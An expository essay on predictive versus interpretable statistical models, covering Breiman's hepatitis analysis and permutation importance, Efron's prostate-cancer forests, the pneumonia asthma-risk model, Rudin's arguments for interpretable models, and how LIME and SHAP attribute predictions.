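Breiman thought the point of a model was to get useful information about the relation between inputs and outcomes, and that a model didn't have to be simple to provide it. He wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes the aim of algorithmic modelling, as he presents it, as finding a function that predicts well, regardless of what the model reveals about how the variables are related. That is a fair summary of what he wrote about the machine learning community, but his own aim went beyond prediction.

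Breiman's main example was a dataset on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. It had 19 covariates (variables recorded for each patient). To predict who would die, he tried a random forest and logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum of the covariates into a probability. He estimated each model's error rate by fitting it to a random 90% of the patients, testing it on the other 10%, and averaging the results over 100 repetitions.

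| Method | Covariates used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess survival | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

Statisticians often rank the variables in a logistic regression by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. Here that method ranked variables 7 and 11 highest, but a regression that used only those two did worse than guessing that everyone would survive. The forest instead ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

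Forests using only variable 12 or only variable 17 had an error rate 6.3 percentage points lower than always guessing survival, about three quarters of the full forest's 8.3-point improvement. Breiman therefore exaggerated slightly when he concluded that either variable provided virtually all of the predictive power.

Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and Breiman used this to explain an earlier result. A Stanford doctor, Peter Gregory, had analysed the same patients and selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. Efron and Persi Diaconis then repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the data. None of Gregory's four variables was selected in more than 60% of them, so Efron and Diaconis warned against taking his choice too seriously. Breiman argued that once a model included either variable 12 or 17, the other added almost nothing, so neither could be selected very often.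 Diaconis and Efron had published the selections for ten of their resamples, and variable 12 or 17 appeared in seven.

Efron reported in his comment that at least one of the pair appeared in 60% of the resamples, compared with 59% for variable 19 alone, so by that count the pair hardly stood out.

### Permutation importance

The forest's ranking came from a method now known as permutation importance. For the hepatitis data, it works like this:

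1. Draw 155 patients at random with replacement and grow a tree on them. On average this leaves out about 57 patients.
2. Use the tree to classify the patients it left out, and record the errors.
3. Shuffle the values of one variable, m, among those patients, so that each gets somebody else's value. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Classify them again with the same tree and record the new errors.
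5. Repeat this for every tree and every variable.

If E is the forest's error rate on the original data and E(m) is its error rate after shuffling variable m, then

importance of m = 100 × (E(m) − E) / E

Breiman's formula defines a variable's importance as the predictive accuracy the model loses when shuffling the variable's values stops it from carrying information. For example, if shuffling a variable raises the error rate from 12% to 15%, its importance is 25%, the relative increase in error.

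Alternatively, a researcher could delete the variable and grow a new forest without it. The two methods give different results for variables 12 and 17. A new forest without variable 12 can use variable 17 instead, and vice versa, so deleting either one raises the error very little. Shuffling keeps the existing trees, some of which split on variable 12 and others on variable 17, so shuffling either one causes errors and both get high scores. Breiman considered this an advantage of his measure.

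It also means that permutation importance describes a particular fitted model. When Breiman applied the same shuffling test to the logistic regression, neither variable 12 nor variable 17 ranked in the top three. The patients and the measure were the same, but the logistic regression relied on different variables.

Hoadley raised a related problem. He expected that if a variable was important in one accurate model, someone could always build an equally accurate model from other inputs in which that variable had no importance.

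### Does higher accuracy mean better information?

Breiman concluded from the hepatitis data and two other medical examples that higher predictive accuracy is associated with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism, and that weak accuracy can lead to questionable conclusions.

The warning about weak accuracy is sound. The logistic regression's error rate was only about three percentage points below that of always guessing survival, so there was little reason to trust its ranking of the variables. As Breiman pointed out, an analyst who never tested its predictions might have accepted that ranking. But low accuracy doesn't always mean a finding is wrong. A large randomised trial can measure a drug's average effect precisely even if nobody can predict which patients will recover.

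The hepatitis data give much weaker support to the claim about high accuracy. Nobody knew the true mechanism, so Breiman had nothing to compare the forest's ranking with. He checked the ranking by testing how well variables 12 and 17 predicted death by themselves. This confirmed that they were good predictors, which is all permutation importance had measured. He also identified the variables only by number, so readers learn nothing about why hepatitis patients die.

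The example also does not show that the data model was at fault. A logistic regression that used only variable 12 had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than the 17.4% for one that used all 19 variables. The larger regression was probably overfitting, since it had to estimate 19 coefficients from 155 patients. As in Shmueli's decomposition of prediction error, dropping variables reduced variance by more than it increased bias. A data modeller who used held-out testing could therefore have found variable 12 without a forest. The full forest was still the most accurate, but it misclassified only about eight fewer of the 155 patients than the full regression did.

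A doctor would need different evidence to estimate how many deaths a treatment would prevent by changing variable 12. That is a causal question, which belongs on the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder, whereas permutation importance only measures association. A variable that only indicates how ill a patient is could have very high importance even if changing it would save nobody.

### Cox and Efron reply

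David Cox of Oxford disagreed with Breiman most strongly. Breiman had criticized medical journals for treating a model of survival times that Cox introduced as a default. Cox called Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics partly a caricature. He thought good statisticians started with a scientific question and chose a model that could translate it into a form they could analyse. In his view, they did not choose the model mainly for how well it fitted the data, which he considered broadly related to how well it predicted. He also suspected that poor data and study design limited conclusions more often than ineffective analysis did.

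Cox's most important objection was that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. But he accepted that a purely empirical method could be better for some tasks, including short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings.

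In his reply, Breiman agreed that under new conditions it was reasonable to build a model from whatever data existed, combined with scientific knowledge. This was a large concession, because many questions in science and medicine, including the X-ray question, are about interventions. But he denied that he had caricatured the profession. Most people who analyse data use standard software packages, and he guessed that they outnumbered careful modellers like Cox by at least 100 to 1. He also checked four worked examples in a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth and found that none reported predictive accuracy.

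Efron wrote that, at both first and second glance, the paper looked like an argument against scientific insight and in favour of "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any program that can read handwritten addresses, but Gregory had also studied the hepatitis patients to understand the disease. Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticize.

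Breiman replied that science tends to move from simple models to complex ones. His example was general relativity, whose equations are harder to interpret than Newton's, but which physicists accept and extract what information they can from. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because physicists propose general relativity as an account of how gravity works, whereas the splits in a random forest are only a means of getting accurate predictions.

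Efron had also asked in what sense variables 12, 17 and 19 were "important" or "not important". Breiman admitted that the question had long puzzled him on and off, and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He had an algorithm for estimating importance but no agreed definition of the quantity it was meant to estimate, which later statisticians would call the estimand.

### Efron returns to the question in 2020

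In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) wrote that Breiman had proved "more prescient than me", since prediction algorithms had come to dominate statistics. He also ran an experiment to test whether an accurate model reveals which variables matter. He calls the task of identifying those variables attribution.

The data came from 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, and recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. Efron trained a random forest on half of the men and tested it on the other 51, misclassifying one. The forest had used 348 of the genes, and he ranked these by how much they had improved the trees' splits, which is a different measure from permutation importance. He then removed the top-ranked genes, trained a new forest, and repeated this, removing more genes each time.

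| Top genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After Efron removed every gene the first forest had used, a second forest relied on 364 others and made no errors. When he removed those as well, a third forest made one error. A researcher given any one of these forests might have taken its top genes to be the key to the disease. The exact choice of importance measure doesn't affect the final steps, because by then Efron had removed every gene the earlier forests had used.

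Efron explains that a forest can combine many weak predictors, and the forests do show that a great many genes are weakly related to prostate cancer. Attribution is harder because it means finding strong individual predictors. In his simplified mathematical model, if there are 100 times as many irrelevant genes, accurate prediction requires only about 10 times as many relevant ones, while attribution requires about 100 times as many.

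The forest's accuracy also depended on how Efron divided the men. He had first split them into two halves at random. When he instead trained the forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it got 12 of the 51 wrong, an error rate of 24%. He suspects that the researchers had recruited the men in that order and that their methods changed slightly along the way. A random split hides such changes because it puts men recruited early and late in both halves.

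*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes Breiman for assuming that cross-validation on shuffled data can measure accuracy. The criticism is fair for the hepatitis and chlorine data, which he split at random. But in the ozone project, the one that failed, he tested his forecasts on the last two years of readings.

Some of Breiman's allies thought Efron overstated the contrast between the two cultures. In their *Discussion* of Efron's paper, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) saw more of a continuum between old and new methods, and expected ideas from each to improve the other.

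### Pearl and Kass on what a model is for

Judea Pearl first read Breiman's paper as a call to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. When he reread it for *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he decided that both of Breiman's cultures were descriptive. They differed in whether people could interpret their models, but neither culture's models could answer a causal question without further assumptions. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) similarly points out that Breiman left out mechanistic models, such as simulators based on scientific theory.

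Pearl nevertheless thinks one part of Breiman's case has held up. He argues that if researchers first use a causal model to work out which quantities to estimate, they can safely leave the prediction to an algorithm that nobody can interpret, and the causal model then provides the interpretation.

A simulation by Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, suggests that this division of labour isn't always safe. They generated data with a known treatment effect and recorded everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. They then used random forests to predict treatment and outcome, and combined the predictions in a standard estimate of the average effect. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of repetitions. With two covariates and 6,000 observations, the intervals did so 94% of the time. With 20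 covariates, they did so 56.6% of the time for 1,000 observations but only 32.5% for 6,000. In a separate set-up with 200 covariates and 6,000 observations, the figure was 0.1%.

Choosing the right causal quantity did not make the random forests' predictions good enough to estimate it. More data made the estimates more precise but did not bring them close enough to the truth. Bradic and Zhu suspect that forests learn too slowly for this kind of estimate, but they say the reasons are unknown. They tested only random forests on a few artificial problems, so other algorithms may do better.

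Kass, who also objects to held-out testing in science, thinks Breiman held data models to too strict a standard. Breiman treated a statistical model as a claim about the mechanism that produced the data, and almost any model fails by that standard. Kass's counterexample is a study of the *Federalist* papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym to support the US Constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the essays.

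The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace modelled how often each man used 165 selected words, treating the counts as random draws from a standard probability distribution. Nobody believes Madison chose his words that way, but the evidence favoured him decisively for ten of the papers and strongly for the other two. Mosteller and Wallace then looked for ways they could be wrong, considering whether a few words had too much influence, whether correlations between words mattered, and whether simpler methods gave the same answer.

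Kass and his colleagues teach their doctoral students to do the same, by finding out what would "break" a model and then reconsidering their conclusions. This test differs from measuring how well the model predicts on average. Interpretability researchers could apply it by searching for the inputs and interventions on which an explanation of a network fails.

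## The pneumonia risk model and the case for simple models

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped doctors could use the predictions to treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. A neural network was among the most accurate models, but the team decided it was too risky to use on patients, for reasons that had little to do with its performance on held-out data. The case is now a standard argument for models that people can read.

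### Eight models with nearly the same accuracy

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The records contained 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

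About 11% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right 89% of the time. The team therefore scored each model by the death rate among the patients it rated safest. Among roughly the safest 30%, the death rate was below 1.5% for all eight models. For any group size from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team estimated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to show that another model really differed from logistic regression.

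The models differed far more in size. The neural network had about 600 weights and used all 46 variables, while one version of logistic regression had ten parameters and used nine variables.

Another of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules, such as one that rated patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used it to show that plain accuracy could be misleading. When they counted both kinds of mistake equally, the program was 89.9% accurate, but it rated almost everyone as low-risk, and nearly 10% of those patients died. When they counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times worse than a false alarm, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the program now rated 35% of patients as low-risk and only 1% of them died, about the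 rate the doctors wanted.

The neural network is often described as much more accurate than the alternatives, an impression that comes from a second dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) analysed in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care, and scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a bad outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

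| Model | Training patients | AUC on 686 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (best version) | 1,601 | 0.863 |
| Simple Bayes | 1,601 | 0.854 |
| 35 learned rules | 1,601 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 1,601 | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 0.829 |

The network beat logistic regression by a wide margin, but logistic regression had done better with half the data, and the team suspected that the way they chose its variables had hurt its performance. The network's lead over the 35 rules, which a doctor could read, was 0.012 and not statistically significant.

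### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later explained why the team rejected the network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

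Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of all patients die. A model that rates asthmatics as safer than average is correct about the patients in its data, but a doctor who sends them home on that basis more than triples their risk. In Pearl's terms, the model estimates P(death | asthma) under the care hospitals gave at the time, while the doctor needs to know the risk of death if they send the patient home.

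Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because they had received the same care as the training patients. A model that predicted the high risk asthmatics would face at home would have scored worse.

Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that using the models to choose between home and hospital meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption failed, and the team had been unable to check it because their data covered only hospital patients. They considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, so they proposed a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to a model's predictions and compare patients' outcomes.

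The second dataset included people treated at home, but this only partly solved the problem. At one cut-off, the neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a bad outcome, so the network seemed at least as safe and would have saved money. But 132 of its 394 patients had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that the assumption that hospital patients would have done as well at home was more plausible for those at very low risk. The asthma patients are a counterexample, because the treatment made their risk low. Accuracy scores can't measure the effect of using a model, but Cooper and colleagues also cited a trial that did. In that trial of 1,743 patients, giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without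 harming patients.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma variable and retraining, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team chose it because they could see the weight and change it by hand.

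### A model made of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the first dataset with a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of death = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(heart rate) + …

The algorithm learns the shape of every curve from the data. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some variables matter in combination, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of variables, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. They fitted the single-variable curves first, ranked all 1,035 pairs by how well each accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten.

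A doctor can follow the arithmetic for any patient. The baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises a baseline score to −1.2 or higher, and a score of −1.2 corresponds to a risk of about 23%.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had a gap because the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Anything considered normal had been entered as zero. The risk from age was flat until 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect changes in health insurance or activity after retirement, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule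 out overfitting or the influence of other variables.

They also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They compared the method with random forests and with boosting, which adds up many small models that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
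| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosting on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put the network roughly level with the additive model.

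Caruana and colleagues measured the models' accuracy carefully but not their readability. They themselves examined the curves and did not test whether doctors would find the same problems. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which someone could read in an afternoon. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so for each of three patients they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk.

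Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves, though readable, reflect correlations rather than causal effects, and that adding or removing a variable and refitting would change the other curves. They can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or making it positive, but they can't determine from the data how high it should be. Every patient in the dataset had been in hospital, so the risk of sending an asthmatic home can't be estimated from it. The repair also depends on somebody finding the term surprising. The cancer term raises the risk, as everyone expects, so a reader would probably not notice if differences in treatment had made it much too small.

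### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions unless they have shown that no interpretable model works as well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a form restricted to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. The right restriction depends on the field, and might be a short list of rules or a requirement that the predicted risk never falls as a risk factor rises.

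Rudin first argues that people usually assume, without measuring, that readable models are less accurate. She reproduces a chart from DARPA's 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and it is not based on data. Rudin finds that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past arrests, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well.

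Readable models can also help researchers improve their data. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. A contest with a fixed dataset would not show this advantage, because entrants can't correct the data.

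Her second argument is against post hoc explanations, particularly surrogates. If a surrogate agrees with a black box 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. Even a surrogate with high fidelity, meaning close agreement with the black box, may work differently from it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to use them nonlinearly. A linear surrogate could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it.

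Complicated models also leave more room for human error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, which would at least show whether the black box is more accurate.

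### Evidence from recidivism and credit

Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
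4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older methods add rules one at a time and may miss the best combination, but CORELS can prove that no other list has a lower total. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

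According to Rudin, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives. This is strong evidence that courts don't need COMPAS to get its level of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. She also cites two studies that found standard and interpretable machine learning methods about equally accurate at predicting recidivism.

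In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition in explainable machine learning. It supplied about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 variables for each. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted a readable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018).

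Their model sorts the variables into ten groups, such as one for the length of someone's credit history. It predicts the risk of default from each group separately and combines the ten predictions in a weighted sum. The model won the FICO Recognition Award, and Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

The result shows that the organisers had assumed a trade-off that did not exist in their own dataset. But credit data suit simple models unusually well, because lenders have spent decades working out which variables to record. One of the 23 variables, "ExternalRiskEstimate", appears from its name to be another model's prediction, so part of the modelling had probably already been done.

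### Why many good models can include a simple one

In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that his Rashomon effect undermines his claim that accuracy requires complexity. She uses the term Rashomon set for all models that perform within a small margin of the best on a dataset. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

The mathematical argument treats each model as a point in a space of functions, with similar functions close together. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of complicated functions, such as high-degree polynomials. If simpler functions can approximate the complicated ones closely enough, at least one simpler function also lies inside the ball and is therefore accurate too.

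Rudin thinks noise in the outcomes makes the set large. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old. Half of the young patients have a 28% risk of a complication and half have a 32% risk, depending on a complicated combination of test results. For old patients, the figures are 68% and 72%. A complex model that predicts each patient's exact risk has an average squared error of 0.2096. A simple rule that predicts 30% for the young and 70% for the old has an error of 0.2100. Few datasets are large enough to show the difference, and if the models only have to predict whether a complication is more likely than not, their predictions are the same for every patient.

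Noise also leads analysts to restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, because it makes flexible models do worse on new data. A larger share of the simpler models perform about equally well.

Rudin states that the argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the complex ones. Having many accurate models does not guarantee that one of them is simple. Efron found several accurate forests for his prostate cancer data, and none of them was simple, though he wasn't looking for a simple model and one may exist.

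Rudin also blames Breiman's methods for the trade-off he saw. Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction, but his trees came from CART, an algorithm he had helped to develop in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole, so he was not grading the best possible trees. Modern computers can find nearly optimal small trees in seconds or minutes.

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that one of the accurate models is readable but, as Breiman pointed out, it also makes it harder to learn about the world from any one of them. Rudin accepts this and treats causality as a separate problem. For example, past crimes can help predict future ones without causing them. To estimate a variable's effect, she prefers to match each person with others who are almost identical except for that variable. Matching would not have helped with the first pneumonia dataset,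 because it included no patients treated at home.

### Images, language and the defence of post hoc explanation

Rudin acknowledges that neural networks are far ahead of simple models on images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a model that misses some of the detail makes avoidable mistakes. This explanation fits language less well, because the words so far rarely determine the next one, yet very large networks still predict it much better than small models do. Her 2018 paper emphasised a different condition, that the data consist of meaningful variables. This fits language better, because a single letter, like a single pixel, means almost nothing by itself, and a model has to construct useful variables before it can predict well.

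This difference may explain why so many researchers expect a trade-off. Rudin's tutorial *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and criticizes most of its users for never trying to build an interpretable model. Researchers who learned from image benchmarks that complex models perform best had little reason to check whether this was also true for hospital records.

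Rudin has tried to extend her approach to images. Her group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies the bird using a weighted sum of the similarities, so the comparisons the user sees are part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, and a user cannot see why two throats receive a high similarity score.

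Critics can accept most of Rudin's evidence and still think she generalises too far. The data science blog Skeptric, in *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), called her and a co-author "hyperbolic" for claiming in an article about the FICO contest that interpretable models always do as well as uninterpretable ones. Caruana and colleagues, whose results she could cite in support, begin their paper by saying that people often have to trade accuracy for intelligibility.

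There are also good reasons to explain a black box after training. Outsiders who want to investigate a company's model can't replace it with a readable one. ProPublica, which may have drawn the wrong conclusion about COMPAS, had no access to its formula. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so anyone who wants to understand how these systems work has to study the networks that exist.

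Rudin's claim that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" applies to surrogates meant to reproduce a model's outputs in every case. An explanation can be incomplete but true. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the FICO entry, presents a method for generating such explanations for any model. For example, an applicant might be told that the model had predicted default for all 594 past applicants whose accounts had an average age of less than 48 months. This statement is exactly true of those applicants, and anyone with the records can check it, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

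Incomplete explanations can also expose mistakes. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, and admits that "even an explainable model" would have.

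## Feature attribution with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

Rudin objected to explaining a whole black box with one simpler model. Many researchers had the more modest aim of explaining one prediction at a time. They mostly used feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A feature can be an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph. Researchers had no list of correct scores, so they needed another way to tell good attributions from bad ones. In LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, an explanation is a small model built to predict the large model's output.

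### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), partly because they distrusted held-out accuracy. They had trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

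To explain the prediction for a case x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model that needs explaining. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in the text experiments simply limits g to K words. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = sum over variants z of πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered version of x, and z′ lists which parts of x it keeps. The weight πx(z) is larger for variants that are closer to x. For a text, the procedure is:

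1. Make thousands of variants of the text, each keeping a random selection of its words.
2. Run f on every variant and record its output.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original.
4. Pick at most K words with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak variables, and fit their weights by least squares.

The fitted weights are the explanation. For photographs, LIME grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

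LIME trains g by ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels come from the model f rather than from the world. It maximises g's fidelity, which is its agreement with f on the variants. Ribeiro and his colleagues therefore used a prediction score to fit the explanation of a classifier, although they distrusted such scores as evidence about the classifier itself.

LIME's developers relied on more than fidelity. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, so they knew which words an explanation should include, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them. They also trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow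 as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

LIME draws its variants of the input at random, so two runs can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME.

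### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the idea behind LIME explicit. They proposed "viewing any explanation of a model's prediction as a model itself", and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all used the same kind of explanation model, a sum of one score per feature. To choose the scores, they turned to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The score of feature i is

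φi = sum over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. The formula calculates how much the prediction changes when i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from two symptoms. It gives 4% to patients with neither symptom, 12% to those with only a fever, 8% to those with only low blood pressure, and 40% to those with both. Each symptom occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. For a patient with both, the averages are:

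| What is known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| Fever | 26% |
| Low blood pressure | 24% |
| Both | 40% |

There are only two orders. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 13. Low blood pressure adds 8 or 14, so its score is 11. The scores sum to 24, the gap between this patient's 40% and the average of 16%.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof shows that the scores are unique, but users still have to work out what the scores measure. If the fever went away, the predicted risk would drop from 40% to 8%, or 32 points, but a doctor might read the fever's score of 13 as the size of that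 drop.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Rudin's warning about high-fidelity surrogates applies even when fidelity is perfect. Suppose a bank's model has two inputs: whether an applicant claims to have a job, and whether an employer confirms it. In the bank's records the two always agree. The model uses only the applicant's claim. An auditor fits a surrogate to the records, and it happens to use only the employer's confirmation.

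| Applicant claims a job | Employer confirms it | In the records? | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Never | Approve | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Never | Refuse | Approve |

The surrogate's fidelity is 100%, and would still be 100% on a million held-out records, but it is wrong about every intervention that separates the claimed job from the employer's confirmation. The auditor would conclude that lying about a job doesn't work, when it works every time. The auditor cannot tell from the records which input the model uses, but could find out by running the model once on an applicant who claims a job that no employer confirms.

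LIME would avoid this mistake because it switches inputs off separately. Whether SHAP does depends on how it computes v. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using the values the other features usually take, given the known ones. Anyone who knows that an employer has confirmed a job also knows that the applicant has claimed one. So if the bank approves half of all applicants, each input gets 25 points, including the one the model ignores. They also let users assume that the features are independent, which makes the calculation easier. The claim then gets all 50 points, which is correct, but SHAP has to run the model on applicants unlike any in the records.

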